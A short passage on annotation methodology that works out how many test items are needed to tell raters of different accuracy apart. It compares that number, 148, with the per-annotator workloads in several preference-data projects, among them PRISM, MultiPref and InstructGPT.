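For two raters with accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, the gap in their scores is twice its standard error when each has answered

*m = 4[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

test items. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, this is 4 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01 = 148. Separating a 0.8 rater from someone who guesses takes only about 18, and separating 0.8 from 0.75 takes 556. On attention tests so easy that careful people get 98% right, about five items are enough to expose a guesser.

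The next table compares the 148 items with how much work annotators do. The InstructGPT figure assumes that 40 people shared about 51,000 ranking tasks equally.

| Project | Judgments per annotator | 148 test items as a share of that work |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanAgencyBench* | about 10 responses | 1,480% |
| PRISM | about 28 comparisons | 530% |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 67 comparisons (median) | 220% |
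| MultiPref | about 184 comparisons | 80% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues' example | 1,000 comparisons a week | 15% of one week |
| InstructGPT | about 1,300 rankings | 12% |

A company with a stable team could spread 148 test items over a few months with little extra work. Each InstructGPT task also involved ranking four to nine outputs, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons, so a test item in that format would provide more information than a single choice, though less than 6 to 36 independent choices. In a typical crowd project, most people leave long before they could answer enough test items. Such a project can catch the people who click at random, but it can't rank the careful ones.
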